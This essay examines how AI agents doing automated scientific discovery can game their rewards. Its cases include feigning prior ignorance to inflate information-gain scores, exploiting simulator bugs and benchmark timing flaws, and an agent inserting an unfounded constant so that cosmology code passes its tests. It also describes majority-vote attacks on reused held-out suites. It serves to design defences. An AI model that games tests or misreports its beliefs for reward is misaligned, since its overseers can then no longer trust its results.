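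Giving extra credit for difficult questions won't fix this. The agent's honest forecast is 50% for both the lamp and the coin, so it expects the same reward from both experiments if the reward depends only on the forecast and the outcome. To tell the two experiments apart, the designer also needs to know what each theory predicts.

### Information about what?

Information gain is calculated from those separate predictions. It is the mutual information I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y) between the theory T and the result Y, the same measure that empowerment applies to actions and outcomes. A second press of the button has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits, because the agent already favours one theory. However many times it presses, its total expected gain cannot exceed its initial uncertainty of 1 bit.

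Viteri and colleagues prove that this works more generally. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent assigns each a probability, a policy that gathers strictly more evidence about them always has a higher expected total information gain. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and that later gains count as much as earlier ones.

Rewarding the agent for how far its beliefs move is not equivalent to rewarding it for information gain. In one of their examples, the world has four unknown bits. One policy reveals all four at once, while another reveals only three, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first policy and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, the first policy earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, because each bit revealed separately adds 1 to the total.

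The designer also has to specify what the agent should seek information about. Belikov points out that a fair die yields ln 6 nats, or about 2.6 bits, on every throw if the agent's uncertainty about the world includes how the die will land. That is nearly five times as much as the first press of the button, and it doesn't diminish with repeated throws. In a rule-discovery simulation in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), when the agent sought only information about the current state of its world, two hypotheses about the rule were still equally plausible after 32 trials. Seeking information about the parameters as well eliminated many implausible models, but information about the models themselves became important for choosing between the last few.

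*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that, by default, selects experiments for what they reveal about which model is right. Another setting also counts information about the models' numerical parameters. Under that setting, an agent could earn rewards for measuring a known effect ever more precisely.

### When the agent reports its own ignorance

Information gain depends on what the agent believed beforehand, and the agent can lie about this if the designer relies on its report. Suppose it knows that the button lights the lamp 90% of the time. It claims that both theories are equally likely, presses the button, reports a new belief of 90% to 10%, and earns 0.53 bits. Then it claims to be undecided again and repeats the process.

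The designer can prevent the repetition by requiring each starting belief to match the previous final one. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) shows that the intermediate terms then cancel when the gains are added up, as they do on a sealed audit. The agent's total reward is at most the uncertainty it claimed at the start, but it can still exaggerate that uncertainty. If it claims to be undecided among 1,024 theories, it can earn up to 10 bits for reporting something it already knew.

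Penalising bad forecasts doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent's score on each experiment is w points per bit of information gain, minus its log-loss. An honest agent that doesn't know which theory is true expects 0.53w − 1 from the button and −0.08 from the ball, so it will press the button only if w is above about 1.73. An agent that knows the answer but pretends not to also earns 0.53w − 1, because a 50% forecast has a log-loss of one bit whatever the lamp does. Any w large enough to make an ignorant agent press the button therefore also rewards a knowledgeable one for feigning ignorance.

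Researchers already train language models with rewards based on the models' own beliefs. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) calculates a reward for asking users good questions directly from the agent's probabilities for what the user wants. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) trains models on Twenty Questions, where the reward for each question is

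log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁,

and bₜ is the probability that the model gives to the secret word after question t. Raising it from 1% to 8% earns 3 bits. Over a whole game, these rewards add up to log b_T − log b₀, so a model could earn as much by learning to give the secret a lower probability at the start as by learning to give it a higher one at the end. This is a weakness of the formula, not something that anyone has shown these models doing.

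A language model can also misstate what it doesn't know without pretending. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers have to distinguish what an agent learned in pretraining from what it learned by interacting with its environment. They also criticise curiosity rewards based on how uncertain a model is about its own output. That uncertainty may be only between two ways of wording the same fact.

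### Discovery systems that look for surprises

A similar problem has appeared in automated research. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and writes code to test them. Its reward is based on Bayesian surprise, which measures how far a result shifts the system's beliefs. The system measures those beliefs by repeatedly asking a language model whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose 8 of 10 answers are "true" before the test and 1 of 10 afterwards. The system combines these answers into an estimated probability, which falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Because the estimate has crossed one half, the system counts the finding as a surprise and looks for more hypotheses along the same line, while still trying others.

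Agarwal and colleagues gave the system 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. This only shows that the system was good at earning its reward, so they also asked people with postgraduate training in science or engineering to judge the findings. About 67% of the findings surprised them too, compared with 11% when the reward was the model's direct answer to whether a finding was surprising. But people didn't find these hypotheses any more interesting or useful than those found with other rewards. The system analysed existing data and did not run any interventions.

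The system asked for the model's starting belief for each experiment without mentioning earlier findings, so it could unintentionally count the same surprise twice. For example, it could count as separate surprises that richer towns have fewer fish in their rivers and that towns with above-average incomes have fewer fish in theirs.

The follow-up study, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), measured how often this happened. Runs of 200 hypotheses produced an average of 85.1 surprises. When the researchers showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking what it believed, the number fell by 31.8, or about 37%. Human experts agreed that earlier findings would have been informative for a smaller share of the supposed surprises, 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

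Correcting the reward did not help by itself. The system explored different hypotheses but found almost the same number of surprises, by the new measure, as before. That number rose, by about 31% on average, only when the researchers also made the system skip hypotheses that earlier findings already bore on and favour those unlike anything it had tested. The new measure still relied on the same kind of model to identify surprises, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the system made more discoveries.

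### Keeping the beliefs outside the agent

In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) removed the agent's stated beliefs from the reward. They trained language models on Twenty Questions using a fixed list of possible secrets, all equally likely at the start. A separate, larger language model estimated how likely each answer was for each secret. The training program used these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain and to update each secret's probability after each answer.

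With 16 possible secrets, a question whose answer is yes for eight of them has an expected gain of 1 bit, while guessing a single secret has an expected gain of 0.34 bits. The agent gets no extra reward for pretending not to know something, because the program keeps its own record of what the answers have revealed. Kriz and colleagues report that the trained models gathered more information and played better than models using earlier methods, including on categories they had not seen in training. The training also improved performance on Medi-Q, a test in which a model must question a patient before answering. Rewarding the expected gain worked better than rewarding the gain from the actual answer, which depends partly on luck.

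The method requires someone to list the hypotheses in advance, which is easy for a parlour game but hard for a system that nobody understands. It also assumes that, once the secret is known, each answer is independent of earlier ones. Kriz and colleagues mention "Is it cute?" as a question with no definite answer. Suppose the answer would be yes 90% of the time for half the secrets and 10% of the time for the rest. Asking once is worth 0.53 bits. If answers are independent, asking again is worth another 0.21 bits, although a real player would just repeat the first answer. The agent can't gain more than 1 bit this way, so the loophole is small, but it shows that an agent can exploit mistakes even in a fixed model of the experiment.

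### Beating a reference predictor

Another fix could be to reward the agent for predicting better than a reference predictor. If the agent gave probability p to what happened and the reference gave it r, the reward is log₂(p/r). The agent now earns nothing for the ball, which both predict will fall, or for the coin, which neither can predict. It also earns nothing on the first press of the button, but once it learns which theory is true, it can earn an average of 0.53 bits per press. Unless the reference learns too, the agent can keep collecting that reward without learning anything more.

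*RLP* (2025) uses this kind of reward to train language models. The model writes out a thought before predicting the next word of a text, and it is rewarded for how much better it predicts the word than a baseline that doesn't think first. The model can't choose easy questions because the text determines what it has to predict, and both predictors see the same preceding text.

An agent that chooses its own questions can look for facts that the reference lacks. It might read the machine's ten-digit serial number and offer to predict it. If the reference assigns every number the same probability, a correct answer earns 33 bits, about 60 times the average reward for the button. The agent could also write ten random digits on paper, seal them in an envelope and predict them, then repeat this with new digits.

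Giving the reference everything the agent has observed and done would remove the reward for both tricks. The agent could then earn more only by drawing better conclusions from the same evidence. But the designer would have to make sure the record was complete and the reference was good enough to detect the digits in the record.

### Letting someone else choose

A designer can also let the agent choose its experiments while an examiner chooses the questions that determine its score. Suppose the agent may do one experiment and must then forecast the result of a press of the button. If it experiments on the ball or the coin, it still has to forecast 50% and loses 1 bit. If it presses the button, it can forecast the same result again with a probability of 82%, which reduces its average loss by 0.32 bits, to 0.68 bits.

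Only the final forecast is scored, so feigning ignorance would lower the agent's score. As with a sealed audit, the examiner must know enough to ask about the button. An agent that knows the questions in advance may study only those, so the examiner should draw them from a wide range.

An opponent with a rival theory might choose better experiments if it is rewarded correctly. If it earns a point whenever the agent is wrong, it will choose the coin. If it instead earns the difference between the two log scores, neither side gains anything from the coin or the ball. When the agent is sure of one theory of the lamp and the opponent is sure of the other, each expects to gain about 2.5 bits from a press of the button, so both will want to do the experiment that distinguishes their theories.

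Even so, an opponent could use the envelope trick, so both sides would need access to the same records. Two copies of the same language model might also share a mistaken theory and so fail to test it.

### Confirming tests in people and language models

People choose uninformative tests even when nobody rewards them for being right. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule, and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. The rule was that the numbers increased. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" might try 10-12-14, then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" each time without learning that the guess is too narrow.

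*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts Wason's results. Six people got the rule right the first time they announced it, and 21 got it eventually. The six had proposed 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every set that fitted it. The ratio was 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong.

A test that fits the agent's guess can still be a hard one. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that it can refute the guess if the true rule is narrower. Suppose someone guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "numbers that go up by two". The set 1-5-9 fits the guess but gets a "no", which proves the guess wrong. The set 9-5-1 breaks the guess and also gets a "no", but both rules predict that answer. A designer who rewarded agents for testing sets that broke their guesses would therefore sometimes encourage the wrong experiment. Information gain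 handles both cases because it depends on whether the rival rules give different answers.

Children's experiments also show that a test's value depends on which hypotheses the learner is considering. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave 85 four- and five-year-olds a virtual machine that lit up when they put the right objects on it. The children usually lit it within half a minute, then kept experimenting for several minutes. They often repeated combinations, which an ideal learner seeking information would not do if it assumed that the machine always behaved the same way. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children may have been considering other possibilities, such as that the order of the objects mattered. If so, the repeated tests could have been informative.

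Jhaveri and colleagues gave Wason's task to language models in 11 configurations, with a range of hidden rules and up to 45 tests per game. With ordinary instructions, every model preferred tests that fitted its current guess. The ratio of tests that did not fit the guess to tests that did ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. In one, they told the model to take a property of its last test and try the opposite. In the other, they asked it to find two complementary rules, one for the sets that fitted and one for the sets that didn't. For the six models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Without such reasoning, the first prompt helped slightly and the second made results slightly worse.

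However, the ratio does not fully explain success. When Qwen3-14B reasoned before answering, its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19, but its success rate rose from 23% to 34%. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to imitate the tests produced with the first prompt. These models did better on a different task, working out which objects activate a machine, so the habit of testing alternatives can carry over to some extent.

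### Good experiments and wrong conclusions

An agent can also run the right experiment and draw the wrong conclusion. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 60 simulated organisms. Each organism had 20 genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and observe three traits. It then had to name the fault and propose a way to restore the healthy traits.

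Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored all 20 and correctly diagnosed 35%. An agent can often compensate for a fault by changing a gene further down the chain, so it could have earned a reward for successful treatment without finding the cause.

In 43 of the 60 organisms, the initial symptoms fit at least one other fault that an available experiment could rule out. Gogleva and colleagues simulated every possible experiment to find which ones would do so. The agents chose such an experiment 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choice. They still ran at least one in 91% of their sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. GPT-5-mini had stopped too early in CausaLab, but here, sessions in which a model ran more experiments than usual were no more successful than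 its shorter ones.

To find out why, the researchers gave the models records of real investigations. When the records came with two possible faults and the result each fault predicted for every experiment, the models chose the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could recognise decisive evidence when they were given the predictions, but they were much worse at working out the predictions themselves. They also read too much into weak evidence. When the two faults predicted nearly the same result, the models recognised only 30% to 53% of the time that the experiment did not settle which fault was right.

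This is a serious problem for rewards based on information gain. Pressing the button was worth 0.53 bits because one theory predicted a 90% chance of light and the other 10%. An agent that can't work out these probabilities can't tell which experiments are informative, and it may misread the results of those it runs. A designer could ask the agent to write down what each theory predicts before every experiment. In a simulated organism, where the designer knows the equations, a program could check those predictions and reward the agent for deriving them correctly from both theories, including the false one.

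## Simulator bugs that pass as discoveries

A simulator's program can differ from the equations its designer intended. An agent that experiments in the simulator learns about the program. If the program has a bug, the agent may study the bug carefully, predict its effects correctly and report it as a law of nature.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of such experiments. They describe how some of Sims's creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances the world in steps of length Δt and treats velocity and force as constant during each step. Suppose a limb with position x and velocity v swings on a perfect spring at a rate of ω radians per second. One step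 gives

x′ = x + vΔt and v′ = v − ω²xΔt.

The limb's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², and after the step it is

v′² + ω²x′² = (1 + ω²Δt²)(v² + ω²x²).

A real spring of this kind would keep its energy constant, but here every simulation step adds energy. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a limb swinging at 1 radian per second gains about 1% in a second, while one swinging at 10 radians per second gains 170%. Ordinary movements therefore look right, and only fast twitching produces much extra energy.

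### Why rewards for discovery pay for bugs

An agent that studied the twitch would find that it works every time, that the effect grows with the speed of the twitch, and that it stops when the limb stops. Most of the rewards for discovery would pay for this:

- Information gain is high at first, because the agent doesn't know whether twitching will move the body, and one trial can settle it.
- Causal curiosity favours the experiment if fast and slow limbs produce two clearly separate groups of paths.
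- Empowerment rises, because the creature can now reach places it couldn't reach before.
- Compression progress is large, because a short rule replaces a long record of unexplained movements.
- Predictions under do(twitch speed = x) come true for every x, including speeds the agent has never tried.

Remedies for noise don't expose a simulator bug, because the bug has the same effect every time, as a physical law would. A sealed audit doesn't expose it either if the designers recorded the audit in the same simulator. The agent's rule holds in the program but fails in water, so its claim is wrong only about which world the rule describes. A score for mechanism recovery could penalise the false link, but only if the designer compares the agent's graph with the intended physics rather than with the program's behaviour.

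### Early cases

In the best-known cases, designers rewarded the creatures and agents for succeeding at a task, not for discovery, and exploiting a bug was the easiest way to succeed.

Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that Nick Cheney and others evolved to move across the ground. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, so the number of cells affected how accurately a robot was simulated. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The program pushed those parts back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly along.

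In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop planes on an aircraft carrier, scoring them higher for causing less mechanical stress. Controllers with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as no stress. In another project, physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got one with every atom at the same point. They patched their energy model but then got a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

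In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps far away. After 380 million games, the seekers learned to get in by dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the fort.

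This "surfing" was possible because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. Whether this is a bug is debatable, since the program did what its designers had written, but they hadn't considered an agent standing on a box. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the hiders pushing ramps through the outer wall, which was a clearer failure of the physics engine.

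Dharna and colleagues describe a case suggesting that rewards for exploration may make agents more likely to find such bugs. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and also received an intrinsic reward based on a language model's assessments of progress. The agent stayed on the first level, ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The scoring program counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick, and the researchers speculated that the intrinsic reward had led their agent to rarer parts of the game.

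### Recent cases

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search in which a language model proposed shapes for solar collectors and a simulator scored them. The paper reports that the first runs produced extremely high scores from impossible designs. Some had disconnected tiers floating in the air, and others exploited the way the optics simulator divided space into discrete pieces. The researchers examined the winning designs with the help of a coding agent, patched the scoring function or the simulator, and ran the search again.

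The same weakness appears in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, sometimes found loopholes in checkers that tested a condition at finitely many points instead of over a whole range. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the checker tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the function can dip below zero between those points and still pass.

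Programs that measure speed have bugs too. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a language model to write faster code for graphics processors. These processors can work through several queues of tasks at once, but the benchmark timed only the main queue, so moving work to another queue lowered the measured time without making the program faster. Of 250 programs the model wrote, 82 exploited this flaw, and the apparent overall speed-up was 18-fold. In *Kevin* (2025), which used the same benchmark, the test ran a correct reference program first and then let the new program reuse the memory that held the reference's answer, so a program that calculated only part of the answer could pass. The researchers fixed this by running the new program first.

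Simulators that are neural networks have errors that nobody programmed. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network that imitated the video game Doom. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from ever shooting, which would not have worked in the real game. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a learned model of a legged robot predicted stable walking for a policy that failed catastrophically in the simulator the model was meant to imitate.

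### Replication in a second simulator

Repeating an experiment in the same simulator is worth doing, although it can only rule out luck. *PhySA* (2026), a study of smoother movement in simulated humanoids, reports a single run in which its method cut joint acceleration by 59.5%. Three further runs in the same engine averaged a cut of 7.2%, which was not statistically significant. But a bug normally recurs in every run, so the designer needs a different simulator to detect it.

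Suppose an agent reports 100 surprising effects, of which 20 are real and 80 come from bugs. Real effects replicate in a second simulator 95% of the time. If the two simulators share no code, a bug recurs in the second 5% of the time. If they share code, such as a collision-detection routine, a bug recurs 60% of the time.

| | Separate code | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects that replicate | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
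| Bugs that replicate | 4 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Chance that a replicated effect is real | 19/23 = 0.83 | 19/67 = 0.28 |

Replicating an effect in a second simulator multiplies the odds that it is real by 19 if the two simulators have separate code, but by only about 1.6 if they share code, in which case most of the replicated effects are still bugs. Simulators with separate code can also share an error, for instance if both treat a soft material as rigid.

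Even the 5% figure holds only if the agent isn't looking for bugs that recur. If the designer rewards the agent for effects that replicate, it can keep trying bugs until one appears in both simulators, just as an agent could keep guessing on the lamp test. The second simulator is therefore more useful as an occasional audit than as part of the reward.

The assumed 95% replication rate for real effects may be too high. *PolySim* (2025) tested humanoid robot policies in several simulators. A policy trained in IsaacGym succeeded 100% of the time there but only 32.1% of the time in IsaacSim. One trained in Genesis succeeded 72.1% of the time in IsaacSim and 4.3% of the time in IsaacGym. If real effects replicated only 32% of the time, an effect that replicated would be real with probability 0.62, even with separate code. A failed replication would lower the probability only from 0.20 to 0.15,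 and a designer who threw out every effect that failed to replicate would discard most of the real ones.

A policy can also fail in a second engine because of a setting. *SKooP* (2026) notes that IsaacGym sets the rotational inertia of a robot's motors to zero by default, and that this value causes failure in MuJoCo. It helps to test the agent's claim instead of replaying its movements. A walking policy may depend on precise timing that differs between engines, but the claim that a heavier robot needs more force to accelerate should hold in any of them.

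### Smaller steps and conservation laws

Shortening the time step is an easy test for errors like the one Sims's creatures exploited. In the spring example, a step ten times shorter reduces the fast limb's energy gain over one second from 170% to about 10.5%, and another tenfold cut reduces it to 1%. An effect that shrinks this way probably comes from the numerical method. But smaller steps wouldn't stop a seeker from surfing on a box, because the rule that lets it push itself along is the same at any step length. They might not stop Feldt's overflow either, since that depends on the size of a number. The test can also make a real effect look like an error in a chaotic system, where a tiny change in the calculation leads to a very different path. In such cases, the designer should compare averages over many runs.

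Checking conservation laws can reveal a bug even when nobody knows where it is. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, repeatedly changed the starting conditions in four physics engines, including ones from Google and NVIDIA, and checked whether the results obeyed basic physical laws. More than 5,000 starting conditions produced errors. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) found that violations of gravity made up 40% of the physics failures it studied, and violations of Newton's laws another 28.2%. The failures often appeared as small deviations in movement rather than crashes, so someone watching the simulation could easily miss them. *NeutronGym* (2026), in which language models design instruments for neutron beams, cites a conservation law that limits the beam's intensity, so a design that exceeds the limit must be exploiting an error, however plausible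 it looks.

These checks only cover quantities that the simulator tracks. An optics program that doesn't model weight can't flag a floating solar panel, and an energy check would miss a ramp that passes through a wall without gaining energy. A momentum check would flag box surfing, since the agent and its box speed up while nothing else is pushed back. But it would also flag every ordinary movement in that game, because the agents always move by applying a force directly to themselves.

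A supposed limit can also be wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote to search for quantum experiments in simulation. He gave it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three possible matching colours, and assumed that the combined state could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found a state with ten. After several days, Krenn worked out that it had also used the uncertainty about which crystal had produced the photons, a technique related to an experiment from the early 1990s. If he had told the program to discard anything above nine, he would have lost a real discovery. A result that breaks a well-tested conservation law is much more suspect than one that exceeds the program designer's own estimate.

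### Randomised physics

A designer can also vary the simulator's physics between runs, so that effects that depend on one exact setting stop working. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) reports that a policy trained with full randomisation succeeded more than 90% of the time in a second simulator that modelled soil more accurately and on a real excavator. A policy trained without the main randomisation succeeded less than 20% of the time in both. This result concerns useful skills, so it doesn't show how many false discoveries randomisation would catch.

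*Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes an AI agent that was writing cosmology software and added a constant of 0.27 that had no basis in the theory. The constant let the program pass its tests, which used one standard set of cosmological values, but predictions for any other set would have been wrong. A physicist found the problem by asking what the constant stood for. Testing with other values would also have exposed it. Varying the inputs helps with speed tests too. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) uses random inputs, among other measures, to catch programs that store an earlier answer and return it during the timed run.

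Whether randomisation prevents an exploit depends on what the designer varies. Baker and colleagues randomised the number of players and boxes, the starting positions and the walls, but box surfing still appeared because they never varied the rule that made it possible. When they removed most of the randomisation, the agents went through only two of the six stages of strategy and never reached surfing, so varying the scene had helped them find the exploit.

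Randomisation also selects against real effects that occur only under narrow conditions. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two signals apart. The circuit worked only on that chip and near the laboratory's temperature, and it needed parts that weren't connected to the main circuit. Random temperatures would have eliminated it, although it exploited genuine physics. A designer who wants to keep such effects can ask the agent to state the conditions under which its claim holds, then vary only the other conditions.

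### Real trials

A trial in the physical world is the most direct check, since no simulator bug can carry over into it. But real trials take too much time and money to run on every candidate, and they don't guarantee the right explanation. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a physical circuit that was supposed to produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. Dharna and colleagues report that one design earned a near-perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The signal looked stable because the scoring program measured only 2 milliseconds at a time. The experiment used no simulator, but its measuring equipment had a similar weakness. Testing the circuit far from the computers would have revealed the mistake.

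People make such mistakes too. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) mentions the reports that neutrinos had travelled faster than light and that a material called LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor. Both reports came from real experiments and turned out to be wrong, but theorists had proposed plausible explanations for each before the errors were found. So an agent's convincing explanation of its result doesn't show that the result is real.

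A real trial can also lead the designer to reject a true effect, for instance if a motor is too weak to produce it or a sensor too coarse to detect it. The designer can reduce this risk by first testing the equipment on a known effect of about the same size. If the equipment misses the known effect, its failure to find the new one is little evidence against it.

### When the simulator is the target world

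All these checks assume that the simulator represents something else. If the agent's job is to find out how the program itself behaves, a bug is as real as any other regularity in it. Lehman and colleagues describe an algorithm that found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert that even the game's original developers hadn't known about. After a certain sequence of moves, the game stayed on the first level and kept adding points, which raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Exploiting the bug is arguably cheating, but the algorithm's finding about the program is correct and new. Feldt's overflow likewise inspired research on using evolution to find faults in software.

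The usual checks can then give the wrong answer, because changing the program changes the world under study. *Scutium gravidus* is a glider in a continuous cellular automaton, a relative of the Game of Life whose cells can take intermediate values and change by small steps. *Intention to explore the role of discretization in the emergence of self-organization* (2022) reports that it stays stable for 512 steps at a step size of 0.33 but breaks up at 0.11 and 0.99. Another glider, *Orbium*, is stable at 0.033 and 0.1. If the program is meant to approximate a system that changes continuously, *Scutium* looks like an artefact and *Orbium* like a real feature, but if the target world is the program with steps of 0.33, *Scutium* is real there. Davis and Bongard (2022), in *Step Size is a Consequential Parameter in Continuous Cellular Automata*, found that changing the step size could also change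 how patterns moved, from hopping to meandering or corkscrewing.

For a target world of this kind, the designer should test the claim in the same version of the program, from starting states the agent hasn't seen. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language models build tools and test hypotheses, while other models assess their reports. An assessor that compared a report with the laws the programmers intended would mark down a correct description of a bug. To avoid this, it would have to check the report by running the program.

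The scoring program can still be wrong about the world it scores. In NetHack, an agent learned that eating yellow mould makes monsters change their appearance. This is a real rule of the game, but the agent had not reached the Oracle, who was still several levels below.

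## Overfitting a fixed transfer suite

A transfer suite is a fixed set of held-out tasks used to measure transfer. Good tasks take a lot of work to make, so designers tend to reuse the same suite. They keep the version of the agent that scores best, stop training when the score stops rising, or use the score as the reward. Each of these decisions depends on the agent's scores on those tasks, so the agent gradually adapts to them, even if it never trains on them directly. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

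### Scoring 60% on coin tosses

Suppose an examiner tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and seals the results. The examiner will mark any sheet of 1,000 guesses and reply with the percentage that are right. Nobody can expect to guess more than 50% of new tosses correctly, but an agent can do better on these ones:

1. It fills in 100 sheets at random and submits them all.
2. If a sheet scores below 50%, it reverses every answer on that sheet. A sheet with 490 right answers becomes one with 510.
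3. For each toss, it takes a majority vote of the 100 sheets and submits the result.

A random sheet misses 500 right answers by about 13 on average, so after the second step the sheets are right 51.3% of the time. For any one toss, the number of correct votes therefore averages 51.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. With k sheets and n tosses, the probability that the majority is right is about

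Φ( √(2k / πn) ) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The agent scores about 60% without reading a question or learning anything about coins.

Voting is much more effective than keeping the best sheet:

| Random sheets | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Either method on new tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
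| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% | 50% |

The usual formulas for sampling error assume that someone chose the sheets before seeing any scores. That is true of the random sheets but not of the last one, which the agent built from their scores. The theorem about sealed audits has a similar limit, because it requires the audit to be accurate for every model the agent could reach, which here means all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sheets.

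The attack works regardless of what the questions are about. The agent could raise its score in the same way if the sealed answers recorded whether a lamp lit after each of 1,000 interventions, so using interventions doesn't protect a suite from reuse.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. With 100 sheets and 1,000 tosses, it would score about 57%. They tried it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards a public leaderboard like those on Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. The final sheet scored well above chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. They also prove that the attack works even if each reported score is off by up to 1/√n, which is about three percentage points for 1,000 items, so rounding scores to the nearest percent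 would not stop it.

### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a "reusable holdout" to make repeated testing safer. The agent can use a training set freely, but a program stands between it and the held-out set. When the agent submits a model, the program compares the model's average scores on the two sets:

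- If the scores are close, the program replies with the training score, which the agent could have worked out for itself. The agent learns only that the two scores are close.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, the program replies with the held-out score plus some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. In the coin example, a random way of guessing would score about 50% on both sets. With a threshold of several points, the program would nearly always return the agent's training score, so the agent wouldn't know which guesses to reverse.

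Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every reply is close to the model's true score until the budget runs out. The number of models an agent can check may grow exponentially with the number of held-out tasks, n, as long as the number that overfit the training set stays below about n². But the constants in the theorem are so large that checking 1,000 models to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten overfits, would take about 17 million held-out tasks. If someone had fixed the 1,000 models in advance, about 530 tasks would be enough. The method probably needs far fewer tasks in practice than the proof requires, but a designer with a suite of ordinary size can't rely on the guarantee.

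*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the method can handle only a quadratic number of "bad" hypotheses. A large network that memorises its training tasks could use up this budget quickly, because it will do much better on them than on the held-out tasks at almost every check.

A designer can't avoid this with a cleverer way to answer every question. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an opponent who knows the true distribution and adapts each question to earlier answers.

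Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, gets around this result by aiming only to keep the best score so far accurate. It announces a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the first coin sheet scores 50% and the margin is five points. Another random sheet has less than one chance in a thousand of beating 55%, so the examiner will probably answer "50%" to all the other 99, and the agent again can't tell the good sheets from the bad.

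For k submissions, the Ladder's error is provably at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), and no method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 26%.

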